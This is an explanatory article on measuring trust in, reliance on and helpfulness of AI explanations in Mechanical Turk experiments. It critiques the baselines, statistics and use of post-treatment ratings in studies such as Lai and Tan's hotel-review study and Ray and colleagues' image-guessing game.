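# Measuring trust in AI explanations and their helpfulness with Amazon Mechanical Turk studies

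## What these studies measure and how Mechanical Turk worked

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a particular output. In this field, an explanation is any information from the system about why it did so, such as highlighted words in a text, a heatmap over the parts of a photograph that most affected the output, a list of weighted factors or a written sentence. Developers hope that explanations will help people understand a system, trust it to the right degree and make better decisions with its advice. Testing whether they do requires human participants.

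For over a decade, researchers often recruited participants for these studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone could pay strangers a small sum for a short task. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). Researchers still run the same kind of study on other platforms.

Most papers on explainable AI don't test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of scientific literature and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. By their count, only 128 (0.7%) included some form of human study. The true share is probably higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts, and looked for a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Their search terms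 didn't include the common phrase "user study". In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five reported an evaluation with users.

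For researchers who ran such tests, Mechanical Turk was quick and cheap. Amazon advertised 500,000 workers in 190 countries, no minimum project size, and payment only for work that the customer accepted. Workers took up tasks in parallel, so a study could reach hundreds of people without anyone visiting a laboratory. Specialists are much harder to recruit, and Suh and colleagues found evaluations with only two or three domain experts. In *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025) reviewed twelve years of papers from the main conference on crowdsourcing and found a gradual turn, from 2018 on, towards explainability, trust and decisions people make with AI.

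### One study from posting to data

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) studied whether an AI system could help people spot fake hotel reviews. They had 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half invented for an earlier project. They trained a simple classifier, which gives each word a weight, on 80% of the reviews, and it correctly classified 87% of the remaining 320. Without help, people do about as well as chance on this task, which leaves plenty of room for assistance to improve their accuracy.

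Amazon called people or organisations that posted tasks, such as Lai and Tan, "requesters". It called each task a HIT, short for Human Intelligence Task. Requesters paid in advance, according to Amazon's *How It Works*. They then wrote a title and description, offered a reward, set a time limit and chose how many different workers could complete the same HIT. Workers browsed a list of open HITs and could often preview one before accepting it.

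Requesters could use what Amazon called qualifications to restrict who was eligible. Lai and Tan required workers to be in the United States, to have completed at least 50 HITs, and to have an approval rate (the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted) of at least 99%. These filters were looser than they sound. According to Amazon's technical documentation page *QualificationRequirement*, location came from the address workers gave, and anyone with fewer than 100 submissions counted as having a 100% approval rate, because a single rejection would otherwise distort a short record. A worker with 60 HITs would therefore have passed the 99% filter however many of their submissions requesters had rejected. Some studies closed this gap by requiring a longer history.

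A HIT could contain the whole experiment or only a link to it. jsPsych is a software library for running behavioural experiments in a web browser. Its documentation page *Integrating with Mechanical Turk* describes the usual arrangement, in which the worker follows a link, does the experiment in a new window, and returns to the HIT page with a completion code. If every worker gets a different code, the requester can check who finished. Requesters also had to stop people from taking part twice, since someone who has already seen one version of a study is no longer a fresh participant. *MTurk & Prolific*, in the manual for the online experiment tool oTree, suggests granting every participant a qualification and then barring anyone who holds it.

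Lai and Tan let each worker take part only once, in one of nine main conditions, which differed in what workers saw. Every worker first practised on three reviews, saw the right answers afterwards, and had to pass an attention check. They then labelled 20 reviews as genuine or deceptive. Some workers saw only the review, while others also saw an explanation, the AI's verdict, or both. In an exit survey, workers estimated how many reviews they had labelled correctly and answered a few questions about themselves.

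Workers earned a dollar plus two cents for each correct answer. A worker with 11 correct answers earned $1.22 for a HIT that took about 11 minutes on average, or roughly $6.65 an hour. Each condition had 80 workers, which gave five judgments on each of the 320 test reviews and cost about $100 before Amazon's fee. This low cost helps explain why researchers with small budgets liked the platform.

Workers were paid only for approved submissions. Requesters had 30 days to accept or reject a submission, after which the system approved it automatically. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only submissions that clearly showed no effort, and remarked that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". A low rating shut workers out of later HITs, so they had an incentive to look conscientious. The bonus also gave Lai and Tan's workers an incentive to be right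 about hotel reviews. Neither incentive encouraged workers to give honest opinions, because a requester can check whether a review was fake but not whether a worker truly found a heatmap helpful. This matters for any study that relies on ratings, and it is separate from the doubts about the quality of Mechanical Turk data, which date from its early years.

### Kinds of explanation

The hotel study used two common kinds of explanation. One highlights parts of the input. Lai and Tan marked the ten words in a review that weighed most in the classifier's decision, either all in one colour or as a heatmap, with darker blue for heavier words. The marks showed workers that a word such as "my" mattered, but not whether it made the review look genuine or fake. In a photograph, the same kind of explanation might be a coloured patch over a dog's ears.

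The other kind uses examples. Workers saw the review alongside the two most similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive. Comparing reviews takes more effort, and workers in that condition took the longest, averaging 14.4 minutes.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared four styles on a weightier task. Their 160 Mechanical Turk workers read short profiles of criminal defendants, saw a prediction of whether each would reoffend, and rated how fair the software's way of predicting was. Each style answered a different sort of question about the prediction:

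| Style | What the worker learns | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | How much each factor counts in the model | A row of plus or minus signs beside "age 18–29" |
| Demographic | How past cases with each feature turned out | The percentage of people with more than ten prior convictions who reoffended |
| Sensitivity | Which change would reverse the prediction | With a different race recorded, the same man would get the opposite prediction |
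| Case-based | What happened in matching past cases | The percentage of people with an identical profile who reoffended |

Influence and demographic explanations are global, meaning they describe the model or its data as a whole, while sensitivity and case-based explanations are local and deal with one decision. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, singles out this difference as one that evaluators should keep in mind. A global explanation may describe the system reasonably well and still leave a worker unsure about the defendant on the screen.

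An explanation can also be a written reason. For a hotel review, it might be, "This looks fake because it says little about the layout of the room." Such a sentence is easy to read, but it may not accurately describe what the system computed.

### Trust, reliance, helpfulness and performance

A hypothetical worker in the hotel study sees the AI's verdict and a heatmap on all 20 reviews, and the AI is right on 17 of them. Afterwards the worker rates the AI 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the heatmap 6 out of 7 for helpfulness. But the worker followed the AI on only 11 reviews and overrode it on nine, and eight of those overrides turned a right answer into a wrong one. The worker therefore scored 10 out of 20, while copying the AI every time would have scored 17.

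Trust is how far the worker says the system can be depended on, and here it is high. The helpfulness rating, also high, is the worker's judgement of how much the explanation helped. Reliance is what the worker did with the advice, and it is low, at 11 out of 20. Task performance is the number of correct decisions, which is no better than chance. If a study recorded only trust and helpfulness, this worker would count as a success for the heatmap.

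Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that researchers should never treat trust and reliance as interchangeable. They use a definition from the automation researchers Lee and See, who describe trust as an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect it. They cite an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

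The confusion is partly about terminology. Lai and Tan report "trust" as the percentage of decisions in which workers followed the machine. Scharowski and colleagues cite that study as an example of confusing trust with reliance, because the percentage measures reliance. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check what the researchers recorded, whatever they called it.

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the measures in use, finds that researchers most often use questionnaires in which people report their own trust. It warns that a single question, though quick, tends to be less reliable than a set of several. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues for collecting both ratings and behaviour, because reliance shows trust in action, but a system that people use while feeling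 they cannot trust it also has a problem. Ratings cannot replace measures of performance either. In the experiments in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), subjective measures did not predict how well people did on the same tasks.

Reliance is hard to measure because a worker who agrees with the AI that a review is fake may have followed its advice or reached that answer independently. With only two possible answers, a worker who ignored the AI and guessed would still agree with it about half the time. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, therefore asked for each prediction twice, before and after showing participants the AI's prediction. A switch towards the AI's answer is much better evidence of reliance than agreement alone. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures what fraction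 of the distance a worker moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. A worker who first values a house at $200,000, sees the AI's estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has moved half of the way. However, giving an answer first may make people more reluctant to change it.

### Comparison groups, reliability and validity

A score means little without a control condition, which leaves out the element being tested. Studies of explanations can leave out the explanation alone or the AI's prediction as well. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compares three conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, and the prediction with an explanation. Only the comparison between the second and third conditions isolates the effect of the explanation.

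Lai and Tan's results show how much the apparent benefit of an explanation depends on the comparison group. Workers were right 51.1% of the time with no assistance, 61.9% when they saw the AI's verdict alone, and 72.5% when they saw the verdict and a heatmap, so the heatmap accounts for only part of the improvement over no assistance. Lai and Tan also gave one group a placebo, a heatmap that coloured words at random. Those workers followed the AI on 73.4% of reviews, compared with 78.7% for workers who saw the real heatmap. Even the random colours raised reliance significantly above the level for the verdict alone. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies they analysed lacked a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations.

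The hotel study uses a between-group design, in which each worker sees one condition and the researchers compare the groups. Ideally, researchers assign workers to conditions at random, so that the groups differ in skill, age or patience only by chance. Larger groups reduce these chance differences. In a within-worker design, each worker sees several conditions, and the researchers compare that worker's results across them. This removes most of the effect of differences between people, so the study needs fewer workers. But workers also learn the task, get tired, or guess what the researcher hopes to see as they go, so a later condition can look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

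Many studies combine comparisons between groups of workers with comparisons within each worker. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, each worker saw only one of the four explanation styles, so comparisons between styles are comparisons between groups. But every worker judged six defendants, two for whom a change of race would have reversed the prediction and four for whom it would not, so these two kinds of case can be compared within each worker. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment can rank the four styles but cannot show whether any of them is better than the prediction alone.

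Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result on another occasion, with other examples or from another rater. If a worker rates the same heatmap 6 on Monday and 2 on Thursday, with nothing changed in between, the rating is unreliable. Validity is the degree to which a measurement measures what it is meant to measure. Ratings can be reliable but invalid, for instance if workers always give high marks to tidy-looking pages.

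The hotel study's exit survey has a small validity problem. Workers reported, yes or no, whether the hints had influenced their decisions, and the results describe those who answered yes as people who "find the hints useful". A worker misled by a hint could also truthfully have answered yes.

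## One study in full: an image-guessing game with explanations

In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues at SRI International (2019) tested explanations with a version of Twenty Questions played on photographs. The AI does visual question answering, which means it takes a photograph and a question in ordinary English and returns a short answer. Its answers are unreliable, so a player who can tell when to doubt them should win more games. The researchers therefore used wins to measure whether explanations help, and they also asked players to rate the explanations. They collected several baselines, and the estimated benefit differs considerably depending on which one is used.

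### How the game works

The AI picks a secret photograph, and the player sees it among similar ones. The player types questions about the secret photograph, the AI answers them, and the player eventually guesses which one it is. The Mechanical Turk version used five photographs, so a random guess would win one game in five. Players started with 10 points, lost one for each question, and got nothing for a wrong guess.

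In one game that Ray and colleagues describe, the AI's answer indicated a toilet, and the fourth photograph had the most prominent one. But the explanations suggested that the AI had also identified a toilet in the fifth photograph, probably by mistaking a sink or bathtub for one. The player asked whether there was a sink, then correctly chose the fifth photograph.

Workers who got explanations saw heatmaps, related questions or both. The software found the related questions by searching an existing collection for five questions close in meaning to the worker's own, and the AI answered those too. If the answers contradicted one another or didn't fit the picture, the worker had a reason to doubt the AI.

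Workers got these explanations for all five photographs, since a heatmap on the secret one alone would have revealed it. They then looked for the photograph whose explanations best fitted the AI's answer. Related questions may help because they supply five extra answers per photograph, from which a worker can often guess what the AI would have said about it. More wins would show that this information was useful, but not that workers understood the AI's reasoning any better.

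### The controlled version

In this version, 69 Mechanical Turk workers played 1,469 games. Ray and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with an approval rate above 98% and more than 1,000 completed HITs, enough for the approval rate to be informative. They warned workers that they would reject careless play, such as picking answers at random.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to four groups. One group got heatmaps, one got related questions, one got both, and one got no explanations. Each worker was to play at least four sessions of five games. In the three groups with explanations, workers saw them in the second and fourth sessions but not in the first and third.

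After each answer, workers rated how much the explanations were helping them narrow down the photographs, on a five-step scale from "Helping a lot" to "Completely Confusing". They gave this rating before learning which photograph was the secret one, so winning or losing could not affect it.

### Results under each baseline

Ray and colleagues reported these win rates, in per cent:

| Workers | With explanations | First and third sessions, without explanations | First session only | p-value |
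|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 66.67 | 64.92 | 62.10 | 0.1 |
| Related questions | 71.48 | 64.54 | 65.45 | 0.0019 |
| Both | 69.03 | 63.25 | 63.75 | 0.03 |
| All three groups | 69.29 | 64.30 | 63.85 | 0.0015 |
| All three, plus workers who never saw explanations | 69.29 | 61.85 | 61.15 | 0.0015 |

They put the overall improvement at 8.14 percentage points, which is 69.29 minus 61.15. The 61.15% is the win rate of all workers in their first session, including the workers who never saw an explanation. They used the same 61.15% as the baseline for each type of explanation. Comparing workers only with themselves gives smaller gains, in percentage points:

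| Workers | Gain as reported | Gain over the same workers' first session | Gain over all the same workers' sessions without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 5.52 | 4.57 | 1.75 |
| Related questions | 10.33 | 6.03 | 6.94 |
| Both | 7.88 | 5.28 | 5.78 |
| All three groups | 8.14 | 5.44 | 4.99 |

The reported gain is larger because the workers who never saw explanations won fewer of their first-session games than the other workers did. Including them lowers the baseline from 63.85% to 61.15%. No group had seen explanations yet, so explanations cannot have caused this difference, which accounts for 2.7 of the 8.14 points, or a third of the reported gain. Ray and colleagues don't give this group's size or win rate. If these workers played a quarter of the first-session games, they won about 53% of them.

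The groups with explanations also differed from one another before they had seen any, with first-session win rates from 62.1% to 65.45%. Workers with related questions later won 4.81 points more often than workers with heatmaps, but they had been 3.35 points ahead at the start. Four equal groups would have had about 17 workers each, and with only five games per worker, groups that small can easily differ by several points through luck. These gaps therefore don't suggest a problem with the random assignment.

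The heatmap result is the least reliable. The 64.92% in the table is an average of the first and third sessions. The heatmap group won 62.1% of its games in the first, so it must have won about 67.7% in the third, slightly more than when it could see the heatmaps. These workers may have improved with practice, learned something lasting about the AI from the heatmaps, or been lucky. Ray and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of heatmaps alone. A later study led by Ray, *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA* (2021), also found no benefit from standard heatmaps. Separate groups of workers predicted whether an image-answering AI would be right, and those who saw the heatmaps were correct 56.87% of the time, against 57.18% for those who saw no explanation.

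Explanations also seem to have reduced the number of questions workers asked. The average score was 6.52 points with explanations and 5.57 in the baseline that includes all workers. These averages probably cover only games that workers won, because if lost games had counted as zero, winners would have averaged fewer than one question each. If so, winners asked about 3.5 questions with explanations and 4.4 without. The gain of 0.95 points falls to 0.71 when the baseline is the same workers' first session, and to 0.55 when it is all their sessions without explanations.

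### Practice and statistical significance

Every worker began without explanations, so the sessions with explanations came later on average, and any improvement with practice would make the explanations look more helpful than they were. Ray and colleagues looked for such improvement in the group that never saw explanations. They found no "statistically solid" change from session to session and concluded that they could compare sessions directly.

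But failing to find a learning effect does not show that there was none. If that group had about 17 workers, an ordinary statistical test could have distinguished an improvement from luck only if the win rate rose by roughly 14 points between two sessions. The test would have missed a practice effect of three or four points, which is large enough to matter compared with a gain of five points.

The results table offers somewhat better evidence that practice mattered little. Across the three groups with explanations, the average win rate without help rose from 63.85% in the first session to about 64.75% in the third. However, this average combines a rise of more than five percentage points in the heatmap group with small falls in the other two.

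A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanations had no effect. The p-values in the table are hard to interpret because Ray and colleagues don't name the test they used or say which baseline they tested against. Elsewhere in the paper they use a z-test for proportions, which compares two percentages and assumes that all games are independent, although games by the same worker are not. The two overall rows have the same reported gain and the same p-value, which suggests that the test concerned the 8.14-point gain and not one of the smaller ones. One label looks like a mistake, since they mark p = 0.03 as significant at the 90% level when it would also pass at 95%.

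With four groups of equal size, a simple z-test comparing 69.29% with 64.3% gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A test that matched each worker's games with and without explanations might give a clearer answer, but it would need the data for each worker. Explanations probably helped in this game, by about five percentage points, and related questions seem to have helped more than heatmaps.

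### When players chose for themselves

Before the controlled version, Ray and colleagues ran one in which players decided whether to see explanations. About 60 people in six teams competed for a cash prize under a time limit, with 20 photographs per game. Players lost one point for each question and two more for each explanation, which also took extra time. Those who chose to see explanations got every type at once, including a list of objects and scenes that the AI had detected in the secret photograph. The list gives clues to that photograph whether or not it explains the AI's answer.

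Teams won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations at least once, and 28% of the 49 games in which they never did. The difference of 19 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.019) and more than twice the largest overall gain in the controlled version. But it is much weaker evidence than the controlled result, because players chose when to use explanations, so the two sets of games may differ in other ways that affect winning. Determined teams may have used explanations more often. A player who asked many questions also had more chances to use an explanation than one who guessed after the first answer. If players used explanations mainly when a game was going badly, the difference could instead understate their benefit.

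Games with and without explanations certainly differed in timing. Players used explanations in 61.2% of the first 103 games and in 91.3% of the last 103, so 40 of the 49 games without explanations came from the first half, when players were still new to the game. If explanations made no difference but practice raised the win rate from 25% in the first half to 50% in the second, the same numbers of games would have produced win rates of 40% with explanations and 30% without them, a gap about half the size of the observed one.

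Players chose explanations more and more often, although each one lost them points and took time, so they presumably thought the explanations were worth it. Testing whether they were right requires someone other than the player to decide which games have explanations.

### Wins by helpfulness rating

In the controlled version, Ray and colleagues also grouped the games by how helpful workers rated the explanations. Most ratings were favourable. When workers chose "Helping a lot", which the paper calls "Excellent", they won significantly more often than in their first session without explanations. When they gave lower ratings, they won about as often as in that session or somewhat less often. The improvement was largest for top-rated related questions and only slight for top-rated heatmaps. When workers saw both types together, they won significantly more often than in the first session if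 they gave the top rating, and slightly less often if they gave a rating below "Somewhat Helpful".

Ray and colleagues conclude that explanations that workers rate as excellent significantly improve performance. This doesn't follow, because they randomly assigned the explanations but not the ratings. Workers give the ratings during the game, and the circumstances that lead to a high rating may also lead to a win.

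A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose explanations have no effect on whether workers win. Half of all games are clear because the AI happens to answer well, and workers win 90% of them. The other half are murky, and workers win 40%. The overall win rate is then 65%, with or without explanations. Now suppose workers play 100 games with explanations and give the top rating in 40 of the 50 clear games and 10 of the 50 murky ones. They will win 80% of the games with a top rating and 50% of the rest. Compared with the 65% baseline, top-rated explanations seem to raise the win rate by 15 points and the others seem to lower it by 15, although no explanation changed the result of any game.

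The wording of the rating question makes this more likely, because workers rated how much the explanations helped them get closer to identifying one photograph. A worker who has almost found the answer will tend to say the explanations helped a lot, so the rating partly reflects how well the game is going.

Statisticians call a measurement like this a post-treatment variable because it is taken after the treatment (here, the explanation) could have affected it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that experimenters often distort their results by sorting or filtering on such variables. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a medical example. If a treatment saves weak patients who would otherwise have died, the treated survivors include more weak patients than the untreated survivors, so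 comparing the two groups makes the treatment look worse than it is. In general, the comparison is sound only if each person would have had the same value of the variable with or without the treatment. Helpfulness ratings cannot meet that condition, because a game without explanations has no helpfulness rating. Nobody can identify the baseline games in which the worker would have called an explanation excellent, so Ray and colleagues had to compare a selected set of games with explanations to an unselected set without them.

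Ray and colleagues defend their interpretation in two ways. First, workers rated the explanations before the game ended, so they could not have praised them because they had just won. But a worker can sense that a game is going well long before it ends. Second, they checked whether workers gave top ratings mainly in easy games. They used a neural network to measure how similar the other photographs were to the secret one, and found about the same similarity in games with explanations rated "Excellent" as in those rated "Completely Confusing".

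The check is useful but narrow. It doesn't cover whether the AI answered correctly, whether the player asked good questions, or how skilled the player was. In the paper's results for games without explanations, players won more often when the photographs were less alike, as one would expect. In games with explanations, similarity was about the same for wins and losses. Similarity therefore seems to have had little effect on whether players won the games that the check covers, and ruling it out doesn't rule out the more plausible causes.

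*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) is a follow-up from SRI International and the University of California, San Diego. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted whether an AI that answers questions about images would be correct. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the AI was right, but with less accurate predictions when it was wrong. One likely reason is that participants gave high ratings to explanations that made the AI look right. If the AI had nearly always been correct, the same ratings would have looked like good evidence that the explanations helped.

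Researchers can estimate a range of possible effects for highly rated explanations without treating the ratings as if they were random. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) describes a method for this that works even when they can measure the variable, here the rating, only in the treated group. To apply it to the guessing game, they would start from the overall gain, which is a weighted average of the gain in games where workers would give a top rating and the gain in all other games. Suppose the overall gain is 5 points and workers would give a top rating in half of the games. If the effect in the other half is between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 5, then the effect in the top-rated half is between 5 and 15. The range depends on that assumption, and readers can substitute their own.

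### Wins by correctness

Ray and colleagues also had three Mechanical Turk workers who weren't playing rate each explanation, from "Exactly on-point" to "Completely Wrong". These workers saw the secret photograph, the player's question, the AI's answer and the explanation. How well the player was doing in the game could not influence their ratings.

Players lost much more often when the explanations were incorrect. Ray and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation can make a player disbelieve a right answer. Correct explanations did not raise the win rate above the level without explanations, except in the case of related questions. Raters gave few related questions the top mark, but players won substantially more often with those rated mostly on-point.

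Bad explanations may well make players lose more often, but these results can't establish that, because bad explanations also tended to accompany bad answers. The correlation between the correctness of the explanation and that of the answer was 0.37 for related questions and 0.33 for heatmaps, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bad answers lower the win rate even without explanations, as the games that had none showed. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to keep the answer the same and show players a good or a bad explanation of it at random, much as Lai and Tan did with their randomly coloured heatmap.

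The same difficulty affects what may be the paper's most interesting result. When most of the AI's answers in a game were wrong, players won significantly more often if at least one explanation was correct than if they had no explanations (p = 0.013). Ray and colleagues infer that explanations helped players notice doubtful answers and ask follow-up questions, which fits the game with the sink. But games with more questions are more likely to include at least one correct explanation, and they also give players more chances to get a useful answer, whatever the explanations show.

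## Experiments that compare separate groups of workers

The image-guessing game had perhaps 17 workers in each group, too few to compare the groups reliably. Mechanical Turk was cheap enough for groups at least ten times that size, and several large experiments rely almost entirely on comparisons between groups.

Each worker sees only one condition, so seeing another can't influence their answers, and they can't easily tell what the researchers are comparing. However, the design needs more workers, and researchers can't observe how one person's judgement changes when an explanation appears.

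### Keeping everything else the same

Besides assigning workers at random, researchers must make sure that the conditions differ only in the feature under test. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had workers estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplies each feature of the apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some workers saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, which made four groups. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price and showed everyone all eight features, so these groups differed only in how the model was presented. A fifth group had no model.

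The first of their four experiments had 1,250 workers, about 250 per group. The researchers preregistered it, recording their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They made the groups large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely workers followed the model. Workers practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the sale price themselves.

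Workers who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). But they followed their model no more closely than workers who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden (p = 0.5), although copying the model would have made workers more accurate on average. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it. Workers who could see the weights corrected this error less, staying closer to the inflated price than workers who couldn't (p = 0.003).

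Three more preregistered experiments followed, each with new workers. The second experiment, with 750 workers and prices cut to a tenth, had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 workers estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model, and the disadvantage of transparency disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted earlier workers from the odd combination of rooms, so they warned half of the 800 workers in the fourth experiment that the combination was unusual. Without the warning, workers who saw the weights again did worse on both of the unusual apartments (p < 0.001). With it, the difference disappeared for one apartment (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for the other (p = 0.101). If the estimates were about equally precise with and without the warning, the evidence that the warning reduced the effect is clear only for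 the first apartment.

Assigning workers to separate groups prevents carry-over between conditions, but not between tasks within a condition. In a pilot for the third experiment, workers gave a first estimate, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate, one apartment at a time. Those with the transparent two-feature model gave first estimates that were already closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. The condition had therefore affected the "before" measurement, so the researchers had workers make all their first estimates before seeing the model.

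*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used a similar design to study a simpler piece of information, the AI's accuracy. In the first experiment, 1,994 workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Workers answered, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some were told nothing about accuracy, and others were told that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same forty dates. To avoid lying to workers, the researchers trained four models that had those accuracies but agreed on all forty dates.

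Halfway through the task, a screen showed workers their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Before that screen, workers who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the others did. In the first half, the stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching and 4.9% of the variation in trust, which workers rated on a ten-point scale in the exit survey. These figures fell to 1.4% and 0.8% for the second half. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

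In a second experiment, 757 workers saw a model score either 55% or 100% in the first half. After workers saw a score of 55%, the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) no longer made a significant difference. But Yin and colleagues could not compare the workers who saw 55% with those who saw 100%, because the two groups had judged different dates. In a third experiment, with 1,042 workers, the researchers varied the model's predictions only in the first half and gave everyone identical ones in the second. The accuracy that workers had observed then affected both switching and trust ratings, regardless of the stated accuracy. Likewise, if only the group with explanations learns how accurate the AI is, researchers cannot separate the effects of the explanations from those of the accuracy information.

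### Groups without explanations and groups without AI

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 workers to guess people's ages from photographs. One group had no help, another saw the AI's guess, and others saw the guess with a heatmap. Some heatmaps were real. Others came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on doctored photographs so that it relied partly on the background, and others were random patches near the edge of the picture. The AI's guess always came from the same good model, so the explanations varied in quality without changing the quality of the advice. The image-guessing game did not separate the two.

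| What workers saw | Average error in years (95% confidence interval) | Rating of the explanation, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) | – |
| AI's guess | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) | – |
| AI's guess and real heatmap | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) | 5.37 |
| AI's guess and heatmap from the flawed model | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) | 5.05 |
| AI's guess and random heatmap | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) | 4.71 |

Workers who saw real heatmaps had an average error of 8.0 years, two years less than the unaided group. Seeing the AI's guess alone accounts for 1.6 years of that reduction, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be chance. Another group saw no heatmap but read that the AI was a fallible teammate called Pat. These workers also had an average error of 8.0 years, although the name gave them no information about how the AI works.

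None of the heatmaps significantly changed how much workers relied on the AI, which Chu and colleagues call trust. However, the confidence intervals don't rule out moderate effects. Real heatmaps could have brought workers' guesses about one year closer to the AI's, and random ones could have pushed them about a year and a half further away.

Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, did find a benefit. Each of their 4,302 workers judged whether one sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. A control group of 882 had no AI. The other 3,420 saw an AI suggestion and were split into four groups by whether the suggestion came with an explanation and whether the model behind it was 89% or 70% accurate. The explanation named the words that had most influenced the suggestion,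 such as "normal" and "clear".

At least three workers judged each sentence in each condition, and the researchers scored the majority answer. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct majority answer by about 1.5 (p < 0.05). For a sentence with an 80% chance of a correct majority answer, that would raise the chance to about 86%. The gain for individual workers may differ, since a majority of three is usually more accurate than a single worker.

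The researchers also tested whether explanations help most when a person's first impression is wrong. Workers gave no first impression before seeing the AI, so the researchers used the control group's majority answer for each sentence. Where that answer was wrong and the AI was right, workers who saw explanations answered correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% for workers who didn't. Dividing the data this way is sounder than sorting games by helpfulness rating, because explanations shown to one group cannot affect another group's answers. But it only identifies sentences that people tend to get wrong, so it cannot show that any particular worker changed their mind.

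It is also unclear whether explanations helped more with the sentences that the control group had got wrong than with the rest. Genc and colleagues conclude that they did, because the effect was statistically significant for the sentences the control group had got wrong and not for those it had got right. The estimated effects are 0.83 (standard error 0.39) and 0.31 (standard error 0.24) on the logarithmic scale of the analysis. They differ by 0.52, with a standard error of about 0.46, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

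The random assignment is also somewhat doubtful because the researchers posted the work in successive batches, each containing only one condition. The condition workers got therefore depended partly on when they were looking for tasks, and people who work on a Monday morning may differ from those who work on a Saturday night. The groups' reported demographics do look similar. For example, women made up 52% of the control group and 55% of each of the other two groups. Yin and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly assigning workers to conditions when they accepted the HIT.

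### One scale, different reference points

Ratings from separate groups are harder to compare than they look. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group of people to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and asked another group about 221. The first group gave the higher ratings. Birnbaum's explanation was that 9 brings small numbers to mind, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind other three-digit numbers, among which it is small. When the same people judge both numbers, nobody rates 9 above 221, according to *What Causes Changes in Judgment and Decision Making Behavior?*

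Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the test on Mechanical Turk and found that Birnbaum's explanation was probably wrong for this pair of numbers. On the original scale, 9 again got the higher average rating, 6.10 against 4.51 for 221. But more than half of the workers who rated 9 answered "9", apparently because they thought the response scale showed the range of numbers they should have in mind. On a slider without numbers, 221 got the higher average, 3.79 against 2.61 for 9.

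Birnbaum's general warning still held. On the same kind of slider, separate groups rated −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58) and 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94). The workers surely knew that −2 is less than 2 and that 9 equals 009, but the minus sign or leading zeros seem to have changed what they compared the number with.

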